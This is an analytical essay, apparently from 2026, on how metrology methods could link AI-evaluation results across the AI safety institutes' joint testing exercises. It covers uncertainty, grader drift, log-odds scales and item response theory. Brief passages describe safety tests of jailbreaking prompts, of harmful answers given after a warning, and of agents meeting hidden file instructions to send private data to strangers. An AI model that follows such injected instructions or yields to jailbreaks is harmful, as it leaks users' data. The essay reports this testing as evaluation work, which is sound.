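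The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects a closer focus on the science of measurement. The members want to build shared approaches to evaluation, a much smaller commitment than the mutual recognition that metrology institutes agreed to in 1999.

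### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model from Meta that anyone can download and run. The results are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

An open-weight model has advantages as a transfer standard because every institute can have its own copy at the same time, and the copies do not drift or break in transit. The copies can still behave differently. The network lists small choices that may change a score, including the hardware, the limit on answer length, the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each word), and the precision of the model's stored numbers, which some hosts reduce to save memory.

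The institutes used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the given passage. Its F1 score falls when an answer includes wrong words or omits right ones. The network also reports a test in fourteen languages, but only the US institute ran it.

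| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their first scores still differed by more than 5 points. They shared their code and output logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, about ten times the uncertainties the other two institutes had stated.

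Those uncertainties appear to cover only random variation from the selection of problems. A score of 94.8 % on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of 0.61 points, and the same calculation gives 0.51 for the US score. Both match the published figures. Differences in software were a larger source of error, and neither uncertainty includes them.

Chance in the selection of problems also matters little when two institutes use the same problems. Their errors are correlated, because a problem that is hard for the model in Washington is usually hard for it in London. If the errors were independent, the 1.6-point gap between the US and UK scores would have an expanded uncertainty of 1.6 and an En just above 1. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would reduce the expanded uncertainty to 0.7 and raise En to 2.2. The two institutes' results therefore probably disagree, by about 21 problems.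 The worked examples may be the reason, since the US and Singapore used the same eight and scored 0.2 points apart, while the UK used a different set.

The close agreement between Singapore and the US is weaker evidence than it would be if neither had seen the other's score. In a key comparison, the pilot laboratory would have kept such details from Singapore, but here the institutes looked for the errors together. Such a joint search is more likely to find faults behind an outlier than behind results that already match.

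For SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The US institute spent extra time optimizing its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's, a gap of about 19 standard uncertainties. Each score describes the model together with a prompt, so the institutes had measured different quantities and neither had made a mistake. A metrology protocol would have had to define the quantity first.

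The institutes did not calculate a reference value. A newcomer could still run the same model on the same public questions and compare its score with the three published ones, but it would not know whether a difference came from its prompts, its software or its copy of the model. The network also acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to distinguish them.

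### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, the members tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), still handle harmful requests safely in languages other than English. The test had 699 prompts in five categories, including privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). The members translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full results.

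Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, including English. A third language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then people at the member institutes judged the responses in their own languages. If the two verdicts differed, the human one counted. On average, 85.1 % of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 % of the other's. These rates have no stated uncertainty. They come from one run per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results.

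Australia also ran the Mandarin prompts and Japan the Japanese ones, with the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing set-ups. A metrologist would repeat a measurement in this way to check whether the laboratory affects the result. However, Vij and colleagues base their main findings on Singapore's runs and do not compare the institutes' scores.

The published figures allow only a rough comparison. Japan reported that 63.7 % of jailbreaking attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model, which means the model resisted about 36 %. In Singapore's runs, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about 50 % of such prompts in Japanese. If these figures describe the same model, the gap of about 14 points could come from differences in computing set-ups or grading, since Japan appears to have graded responses automatically and Singapore relied on human graders.

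Grading was itself a large source of variation. The automatic judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 % of responses in Japanese, 15.0 % in Telugu and 10.6 % in Mandarin, most commonly because it accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. Human graders also disagreed with each other. Korea's four reviewers differed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 % of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, which leaves up to a fifth attributable to the graders. The Japanese team also pointed out that the graders could see the model's name and the automatic verdict.

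Translation and local law sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds harmless. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant to elicit an infringement asked for something legal. These changes are like a weight changing mass on its way to the next laboratory. A correction would have to be worked out prompt by prompt.

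The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and on a benchmark from France, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and Korea supplied translations. Because only the UK ran the tests, they could not reveal differences between institutes. Unlike in November, the members had agreed on prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review afterwards.

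### Agents

The members published a third exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. It tested agents, AI models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the main aim was to understand the methods rather than examine the scores. The US was not among the named participants.

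Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both parts in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the first, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send private data to a stranger. Depending on the language, Model A passed 33 % to 57 % of the tasks and Model B passed 14 % to 35 %.

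With one run of 156 tasks, a pass rate of 57 % has a standard uncertainty of about 4 points from the limited number of tasks alone. Model A passed 57.1 % of tasks in English and 47.4 % in Farsi. If the errors were independent, that difference would have an En of about 0.86, so it could be due to chance. Within the report, the Canadian team gives the English rate as 57.1 % and the French team gives it as 60 %, possibly because they treated unclassifiable responses differently.

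Korea also ran Model A, at eleven temperatures with five repeats each, and used the same two automatic judges as Singapore. It found no significant effect of temperature. Although both institutes tested the same model on the same kind of task, Korea's runs were meant to test the effect of temperature, and Seah and colleagues do not use them to check Singapore's results.

The cybersecurity part had a tighter protocol. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 challenges in Cybench and 79 easier ones in the Intercode benchmark. They shared a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, the same tools, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). For Cybench, they all used code from CAISI. Each institute then varied different settings.

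This part also treated uncertainty most carefully. The analysts fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, related to the random-effects models that Bodnar and Possolo used for weights, and gave 95 % intervals for each effect. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell 39 % between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. The summary of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

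The best-fitting model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. Because the institutes varied different settings, a difference between their computers could look like an effect of one of those settings. A term for the institute, estimated from the shared baseline, could have shown whether the three institutes' results agreed.

Faults in the test environment affected some results. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 % of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13 % of Model E's. In one task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. More capable models might have worked around these faults, so the scores may understate some models' abilities more than others'.

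The exercise produced no reference value, and Models A to F are anonymous, so an evaluator that did not take part does not know which models to run. In the second exercise, the network named the models but did not say which results came from which model. Anonymity suits an exercise about methods, but it prevents others from using these results as reference points.

### What the 2026 documents settle

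In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should state their objective, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and include uncertainty estimates. Whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use depends on the objective.

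The network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It recommends that evaluators always keep scoring comparable by using the same criteria and graders, but prompts and settings may differ. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, evaluators may adapt the prompt to the model, because an unsuitable prompt reveals little.

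This is reasonable for a single evaluator that compares several models, but it leaves the SQuAD 2.0 problem unsolved. The UK and the US could both follow the guidance, report that they had pursued different objectives, and still publish scores 9.4 points apart. The document defines comparability as comparison across models, versions or points in time, and does not list evaluators. It recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample, which addresses one of the largest sources of variation in the second exercise. It does not cover agents or the interpretation of results.

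UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expects agreement on best practice to make evaluations more comparable, and announces further work on agents. The members left several questions open in February, and some members have since published their own answers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications, since these are what people use. An application is harder to circulate than a model because it includes other software and may change without notice.

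Another open question is how much evaluators should disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), favours as much transparency as possible but recommends withholding sensitive details, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. The best-practice document likewise recommends keeping questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. In a joint test, several institutes need the same questions, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. Public benchmarks avoid this problem, but models may have been trained on them.

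### Institutes that took part more than once

The next table shows which members ran models in each exercise. Members that only translated, graded or analysed are not in it.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0 | safeguards in ten languages | fraud and leaks in nine languages |
| UK | GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0 | Cybench, French benchmark | Cybench, Intercode |
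| US | GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0, fourteen-language test | – | – |
| Australia | – | safeguards in Mandarin | Cybench, Intercode |
| Japan | – | safeguards in Japanese | – |
| EU AI Office | – | – | Cybench, Intercode |
| France | – | – | fraud and leaks, with another model |
| South Korea | – | – | fraud and leaks, with varied settings |

Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises and Australia in two, so they have the most experience of the work a linking laboratory would do. But their results cannot serve as a link, because no institute repeated a measurement from one exercise to the next. The UK came closest, by running Cybench in two exercises. In February it tested Mistral Large at a temperature of 1 and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. In July it tested Models E and F with a baseline temperature of 0.7 and a limit on tokens. Because both the model and the conditions had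 changed, a difference between the two scores would not show how consistently the UK measures.

The network also overlaps with smaller groups. The US and UK institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, so either institute could link the pair's work to the network's. France is a member of the network and also belongs to the European Union, whose AI Office is a separate member, so France could help link a European comparison to one run by the network.

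Japan, South Korea and Singapore could do the same for Asia, and all three have run models in a joint exercise. Kenya is the only African member. It wrote fraud tasks, worked on the Kiswahili material and helped to analyse the agents' behaviour, but Singapore ran the models on Kenya's tasks. For a group of African evaluators to have a link through their own region, Kenya would first need to run a shared test itself.

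## How common evaluators could tie AI testing networks together

No evaluator in the international network has repeated a measurement from one joint exercise to the next, so nothing links the exercises yet. A link would start with a central exercise, in which several evaluators run the same test on one frozen model and agree on a reference score. A regional group would later hold its own exercise, perhaps on a newer model, and at least two evaluators would take part in both. The differences between these evaluators' scores in the two exercises would give the linking correction h, which any other regional evaluator could use to compare its score with the reference score.

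Such a comparison tests the evaluators, not the models. Just as institutes weigh the same travelling weight to check how well each of them measures, evaluators could test the same frozen model to see how much of a score comes from their own prompts, software and graders.

Nobody appears to have published this scheme as a whole, but two papers make the general case for it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI evaluation has "little in the way of metrology" and proposes a formal theory of measurement. *Reality Check* (2025) treats metrology as the basis for estimating uncertainty from both random and systematic errors. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, comes closest to a design. It calls for replication by several laboratories and a panel of open-weight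 "sentinel" models that evaluators test repeatedly. The panel is meant to track models over time, but it could also be used to compare evaluators.

### Parts that exist and parts that are missing

| Part of a metrology link | Counterpart in AI testing | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer standard | a frozen open-weight model | available |
| Protocol | the same questions, prompts, settings and graders | three evaluators shared a baseline in July 2025 |
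| KCRV | an agreed reference score with an uncertainty | missing |
| Linking laboratories | evaluators that repeat one test in two exercises | missing |
| Uncertainty budget | separate random and systematic parts | missing |
| Regional comparison | an exercise run by a regional group | missing |
| Consultative Committee and KCDB | a body that approves results and a database of deviations | missing |

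A linking evaluator must be able to run the tests itself, twice. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, checked the published reports for what each of the ten members did in the three joint exercises, and found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of them. The reports do not show whether the two countries chose not to or were unable to. Running a test a second time requires lasting access to computing power, the model and the questions. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on grants, credits or cooperation agreements that end with the project. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise receive direct access to the models for several years and the right to keep using the questions and tools. They recommend this to protect evaluators' independence, but a linking evaluator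 would need the same terms.

Record-keeping is further along. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for these details, which published score tables often omit, and a public repository covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. An analyst could use such records to see what an evaluator changed between two exercises, but not how much the change affected its scores.

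If the model and the questions are public, a newcomer can run the central test itself and needs no link. A link is useful when the central questions are secret, for example because they concern biological weapons, or when the regional group wants to test in its own languages or on a model its members use.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In the central exercise, evaluators agree on a reference score of 50 % for a frozen model, with a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point. Evaluators P and Q take part in this exercise and then in a regional one on another model. Evaluator R takes part only in the regional exercise.

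| Evaluator | Central score | Regional score | h_c | u(h_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52 | 58 | −6 | 1.5 |
| Q | 47 | 54 | −7 | 2.0 |
| R | – | 49 (u = 2.5) | – | – |

P's and Q's results differ by 5 points on the central model and 4 on the regional one, so their biases are fairly steady. Weighting each evaluator's difference by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives P 64% of the weight and Q 36%, so h = −6.4 with a standard uncertainty of 1.2.

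R's deviation from the reference score is 49 − 6.4 − 50 = −7.4. Its standard uncertainty is √(2.5² + 1.2² + 1²) = 2.9, so U is 5.9 and En is −1.25, which means that R's result disagrees with the reference score. Scores on the regional model tend to be about 6 points higher, so R's 49 is worse than it looked beside the reference score of 50. R's prompts or software got much less out of the regional model than the other evaluators' did.

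If P had improved its test software between the two exercises and scored 66 instead of 58 in the regional one, its difference would be −14 and h would be −11.5. R's deviation would grow from −7.4 to −12.5, even though R had done nothing differently.

P's difference and Q's are now 7 points apart, with a standard uncertainty of √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5, which gives an En of 1.4. The analysts would know from this that P or Q had changed, but would have to look at their records to learn which. If P had been the only link, R's deviation would have been −15.0 and the scores would have shown no sign of a problem.

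Even with two linking evaluators, the check detects only large changes. P would have to gain more than 6 points before the gap exceeded its expanded uncertainty of 5.0. If P gained 5 points, the change would go undetected and R would lose 3.2 points.

P could avoid the problem by running the old central model again with its new software. If the software adds 8 points there too, P now scores 60 on the central model and 66 on the regional one. The difference is −6 again, and R's deviation returns to −7.4. Metrologists can seldom do this, because by the time of the regional comparison the worldwide transfer standard has been returned or has drifted. With an open-weight model, P needs only the files and some computing time. A sensible protocol would therefore have every linking evaluator run both models in the same few weeks with the same software. Earlier changes in how an evaluator tests would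 then no longer matter, but the link would still assume that the evaluator's bias is the same on both models.

### Why an evaluator's scores drift

If evaluators do not rerun the old model, several things besides better software can change their scores. According to NAAIMES, a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how the provider processes requests in batches. The company that hosts an open-weight model can also affect scores, for example by shortening the text it accepts, and a faulty template can weaken a model without any visible error. A "frozen" model therefore has to include the software that runs it as well as its own files.

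The developer of a closed model can replace it without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a paper with contributors from the UK institute, reports that the statistical profile of a model's answers can reveal such a replacement. That would be useful, but an evaluator that detects a replacement still has no way to get the old model back.

Graders also change over time. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge, and Costa cites evidence that the same responses can receive different scores from different judges. An evaluator that has kept its logs can measure this effect by giving the old responses to the new judge and comparing the two sets of verdicts, without running the tested model again.

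Random variation between runs is easier to handle. Seah and colleagues had two models attempt each hacking challenge in the Intercode benchmark ten times. Of the 79 tasks, Model F solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The success rate over the whole benchmark was much steadier, with a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5.5 points between attempts. An average over ten attempts would then have a standard uncertainty of about 0.6 to 1.7 points, and a difference between two such averages about 0.9 to 2.5, so the values of 1.5 and 2.0 in the invented example are realistic for this part of the uncertainty. Ten attempts were hardly better than five.

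NAAIMES officially advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This helps a single evaluator notice that it is running a damaged copy of a model, but it would cause trouble in a linked comparison. If every participant keeps looking for faults until its score is close to the published one, their scores will agree whether or not their methods do. The organizers could use questions for which no scores exist, or collect all the results before anyone compares them, as the pilot does in a key comparison.

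### Whether a bias carries over to another model

A laboratory's balance that reads 0.5 mg too high for one steel weight will probably do so for the next. It is much less clear that an evaluator whose set-up lowers one model's score by 5 points will lower another's by the same amount. In the July 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues ran two models on Intercode with three versions of the prompt, which provides a rough test. The figures are average success rates in per cent, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

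| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 67.5 | 56.5 |
| added instructions to reason | 62.0 (−5.5) | 55.6 (−0.9) |
| step-by-step instructions and a worked example | 62.8 (−4.7) | 50.8 (−5.7) |

Suppose three evaluators differ only in their prompts. The one that gives a worked example scores both models about 5 points lower than the baseline evaluator does, so its bias almost cancels in a link from Model E to Model F. The one that only adds instructions to reason has a bias of −5.5 on one model and −0.9 on the other, so a link through it would be wrong by 4.6 points. Chance could explain this 4.6-point error. Its standard uncertainty would be about 2.8 points if all four averages involved were as variable as Model E's was with the added instructions. The exercise's overall statistical model also found no significant effect of prompts. Still, an error of this size would be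 larger than any other term in the invented budget.

Temperature is a clearer case, because raising it lowered Model E's performance and left Model F almost unaffected. Model F could choose each word fragment only from its 64 most likely candidates, while Model E had no such limit, so the same temperature allowed Model E far more variety. Seah and colleagues suspect this caused the difference. An evaluator that habitually tests at a high temperature would have a large bias on Model E and almost none on Model F. Protocols can prevent this by fixing all the sampling settings. They can also set the token limit well above what the models use productively, which in this exercise was less than a million tokens.

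A very repeatable grader could link networks even if it were biased, provided the bias was constant and so cancelled. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of scoring the same 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language-model judge agreed with itself 98.2 % of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 % of the episodes. That agreement ranged from 48.8 % for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks to 68.3 % for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, so a constant bias is unlikely. These rates don't show in which direction the judge erred, so they don't give the size of the error in a link.

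A judge may also favour models from its own developer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5's answers scored about 10 percentage points higher with the judge from its own developer than with judges from other developers, after allowing for each judge's general leniency. The 95 % interval just includes zero. If the effect is real and evaluator P uses such a judge, P's regional score would be about 10 points too high whenever the regional model came from the judge's developer and the central one did not. Running the central model again would not reveal this, but Q's results might if Q used a judge from a different company.

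At least one existing benchmark already relies on a grader's bias carrying over from one system to another. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that grades each AI system relative to a reference system, made up of the two best-scoring models among small, fairly open ones. Because the automatic grader makes similar mistakes on the reference system and the system under test, most of its bias should cancel out. The reference system will improve as better small models appear, so grades from different years are relative to different standards, whereas a KCRV stays fixed.

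### Percentages and log-odds

Adding h to a score assumes that 6 points mean the same everywhere on the scale. This fails near the top, where a bias of +8 would push a score of 95 % past 100 %. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which for a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 at 50 %, 2.2 at 90 % and 4.6 at 99 %, so the scale stretches towards the ends. P's gain from 58 to 66 % is 0.34 in log-odds. The same gain in log-odds would lift a model from 90 % to only 92.7 %.

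In the invented example, R's deviation is −7.4 whether it is calculated in percentage points or in log-odds and converted back, because all the scores are close to 50 %. But suppose the regional model is much stronger, and P, Q and R score 92, 90 and 84 on it. The plain correction is −41.1, which puts R at 42.9, or 7.1 points below the reference score. In log-odds, R's linked score is about 33 and its deviation about −17, because a gap of six to eight points near the top of the scale corresponds to a much larger gap in the middle.

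Costa provides some evidence that log-odds suit AI scores better than percentages. The data link different versions of a benchmark through models that have taken both, which serve as the linking laboratories. If a constant correction is enough, a plot of new scores against old ones has a slope of 1. For six models that had taken MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 in percentages and 0.98 in log-odds. In percentages, a 10-point gap between two models on the old exam became about 13 points on the new one, so adding a constant could not convert old scores into new ones.

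Log-odds are not a general solution, though. For seven models scored on two versions of a test by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, the slope was 1.21 even on a logarithmic scale (95 % interval 1.02 to 1.39). The samples are also too small to settle much. Costa calculates that they could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25 % or more, and that detecting a 10 % difference would take roughly 23 to 31 common systems.

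A slope estimated from common evaluators would run into the same limit, and the network has only ten members. With two linking evaluators, nobody can test the slope, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The organizers would have to choose the scale before the exercise, as CCPR asks analysts to do for lamps. They could make the choice matter less by picking a regional test whose scores are close to the central ones.

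### Evaluators that share tools

The calculation of h treats P's and Q's differences as independent, but many evaluators use the same software. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot because they reduce programming mistakes and make results easier to repeat. In the cybersecurity part of the July 2025 exercise, the evaluators shared the test code and, at the UK's suggestion, some of the code that connected the models to the tests.

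Suppose P and Q use the same framework, and an update adds 8 points to both their scores. Their differences are then −14 and −15, only 1 point apart, so the check does not detect the change. If R has not installed the update, its deviation falls to −15.4. If it has, its score also rises by 8 and its deviation stays at −7.4. A change in shared software therefore distorts the results only of evaluators that don't use that software.

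Correlation also makes the link less certain. If the errors in P's and Q's differences have a correlation coefficient of 0.5, the uncertainty of h rises from 1.2 to about 1.5, the same as with P alone. Q can still help catch mistakes that only P makes, but it no longer makes the result more precise.

The public record of AI capabilities is already concentrated in this way. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from a single programme at METR, so Costa counts the whole record as equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Metrologists ask every participant where its scale comes from. AI evaluators could similarly declare their framework, judge, prompts and the origin of their questions, and organizers would benefit from choosing linking evaluators whose declarations differ.

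### Linking through shared questions or shared test-takers

Examination boards have a similar problem when students sit different papers in different years. They solve it either with common items, which are questions that appear in both papers, or with common test-takers, who sit both. The shared questions or students connect the papers, so the boards don't need to assume that an examiner's bias is constant.

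The usual mathematical tool is item response theory. In a common version of it, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 % chance. Because only the difference θ − b matters, an analyst can add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale and adjust a, without changing any prediction. Two papers that analysts fit separately therefore end up on scales with different zeros and different units. The shared questions or test-takers, known as anchors, fix both. A linking correction h fixes only the zero.

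AI models don't tire, so the same models can answer every question in a benchmark, which human examinees rarely do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides a large benchmark into subsets to save computation and fits each one separately. It can then join the subsets because the same models answered all of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and dropped models tested on three or fewer benchmarks because they would connect the benchmarks too little. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 83 % and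 93 % on WinoGrande, a gap of 10 points. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26 % and 50 %, a gap of 24 points.

The predictions fit reasonably well on benchmarks with many scores, but not everywhere. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, because one number cannot describe a model with uneven abilities. It took three factors to describe the safety data in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which came from 192 models on eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

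*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links successive versions of a changing question bank. Its method tolerates changes in a few anchor questions as long as the set as a whole stays stable. It also repeats the linking calculation for every sample of plausible parameter values, so the final results include the link's uncertainty and its correlation with the other errors. Metrologists use the covariance between h and the KCRV for the same purpose. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) shows in simulations that, without such a model, simple averages can put systems in the wrong order when they face different questions that vary widely in difficulty.

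For comparing evaluators, however, most of these methods have a gap, because they contain no term for the evaluator. Ho and colleagues took part of their data from outside sources that had tested models in different ways. If one evaluator's prompt adds 9 points, as the US institute's did on a reading test in the network's first exercise, the formula credits the extra points to the model. Costa mentions a remedy from educational testing, in which the model has a further term for each rater's severity. With g for an evaluator's effect on scores, and a set to 1, the formula becomes

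ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b + g

If one evaluator gives two models the same questions and subtracts the results, b and g cancel, leaving the difference between the two abilities. This difference is the linking correction in log-odds. Item response theory and the metrologists' link therefore use the same calculation, and both assume that g does not depend on the model. Item response theory also allows the two exercises to share only some of their questions.

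It also needs more than overall scores, since the analyst has to know which questions each model got right. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each question. For confidential tests, they could identify the questions by number and keep the text secret.

Shared questions can also drift. If a question leaks and developers train later models on it, it becomes easier for those models only. Translation can change a question too, as it did in the multilingual exercise. A frozen model is the steadier anchor because it cannot learn leaked questions.

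Item response theory can also shorten tests. For several of the safety benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to recover the full score, at 1 to 3 % of the cost. That would suit a regional evaluator with little money, but ten questions are too few to test the evaluator itself well. If its software misreads 5 % of the answers, ten questions have only a 40 % chance of including an error.

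### Models that change faster than comparisons finish

The worldwide power comparison CCEM-K5.2017 took eight years from the first measurement to the approved report. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year on their scale. At that rate, ability would rise by 4.4 units in eight years, about four times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. If an AI comparison took as long as the power comparison, its report would describe how well evaluators had tested models that were no longer in use.

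This objection is only partly right. The frozen model does not have to be a good one, just as a travelling weight does not have to be new, because the comparison measures the evaluators' deviations from the reference score. The objection is stronger on whether those deviations indicate how the same evaluators test current models. An institute that handles reading-comprehension questions well may be poor at testing an agent that works for hours with dozens of tools. According to UK AISI, the network's next best-practice work will concentrate on agents, so a comparison limited to question-and-answer tests would miss most of what the network's members will be doing.

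Using copies of a model would avoid the transport delays that lengthened the power comparison. The network published its three exercises within nine months, so short cycles are possible, but sustaining them may be harder. In November 2026, sixteen months after the last exercise came out, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises.

Short cycles add uncertainty. If a new exercise replaced the old one every six months and each link had an independent standard uncertainty of 1.2 points, as in the invented example, the chain back to the original reference score would contribute 2.9 points after three years, more than R's own 2.5. Keeping some of the old frozen models in each new round would shorten the chain, as long as those models still score well above zero on the new tests.

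A permanent hub would remove the need for rounds. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a possible host. Since July 2026, NIST has offered to use secret data to test models that their owners volunteer, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme currently compares models, not evaluators, but it could do both if it worked like the BIPM's system for radioactive samples. An evaluator would test any open-weight model and report the model's name and score to the hub. The hub would test the same model with software that it never changed, and the difference between the two scores would be the evaluator's deviation from the hub. These deviations would make it possible to compare evaluators that had never worked in the same year or on the same model.

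The main weakness of such a hub would be the rule that it never change its software. Software from 2026 may not bring out the full abilities of a model from 2028, so the hub's scores would become too low, by different amounts for different models. The hub would eventually have to replace its set-up and run both the old and new versions on the same models for a while, which would again be a link through a common laboratory.
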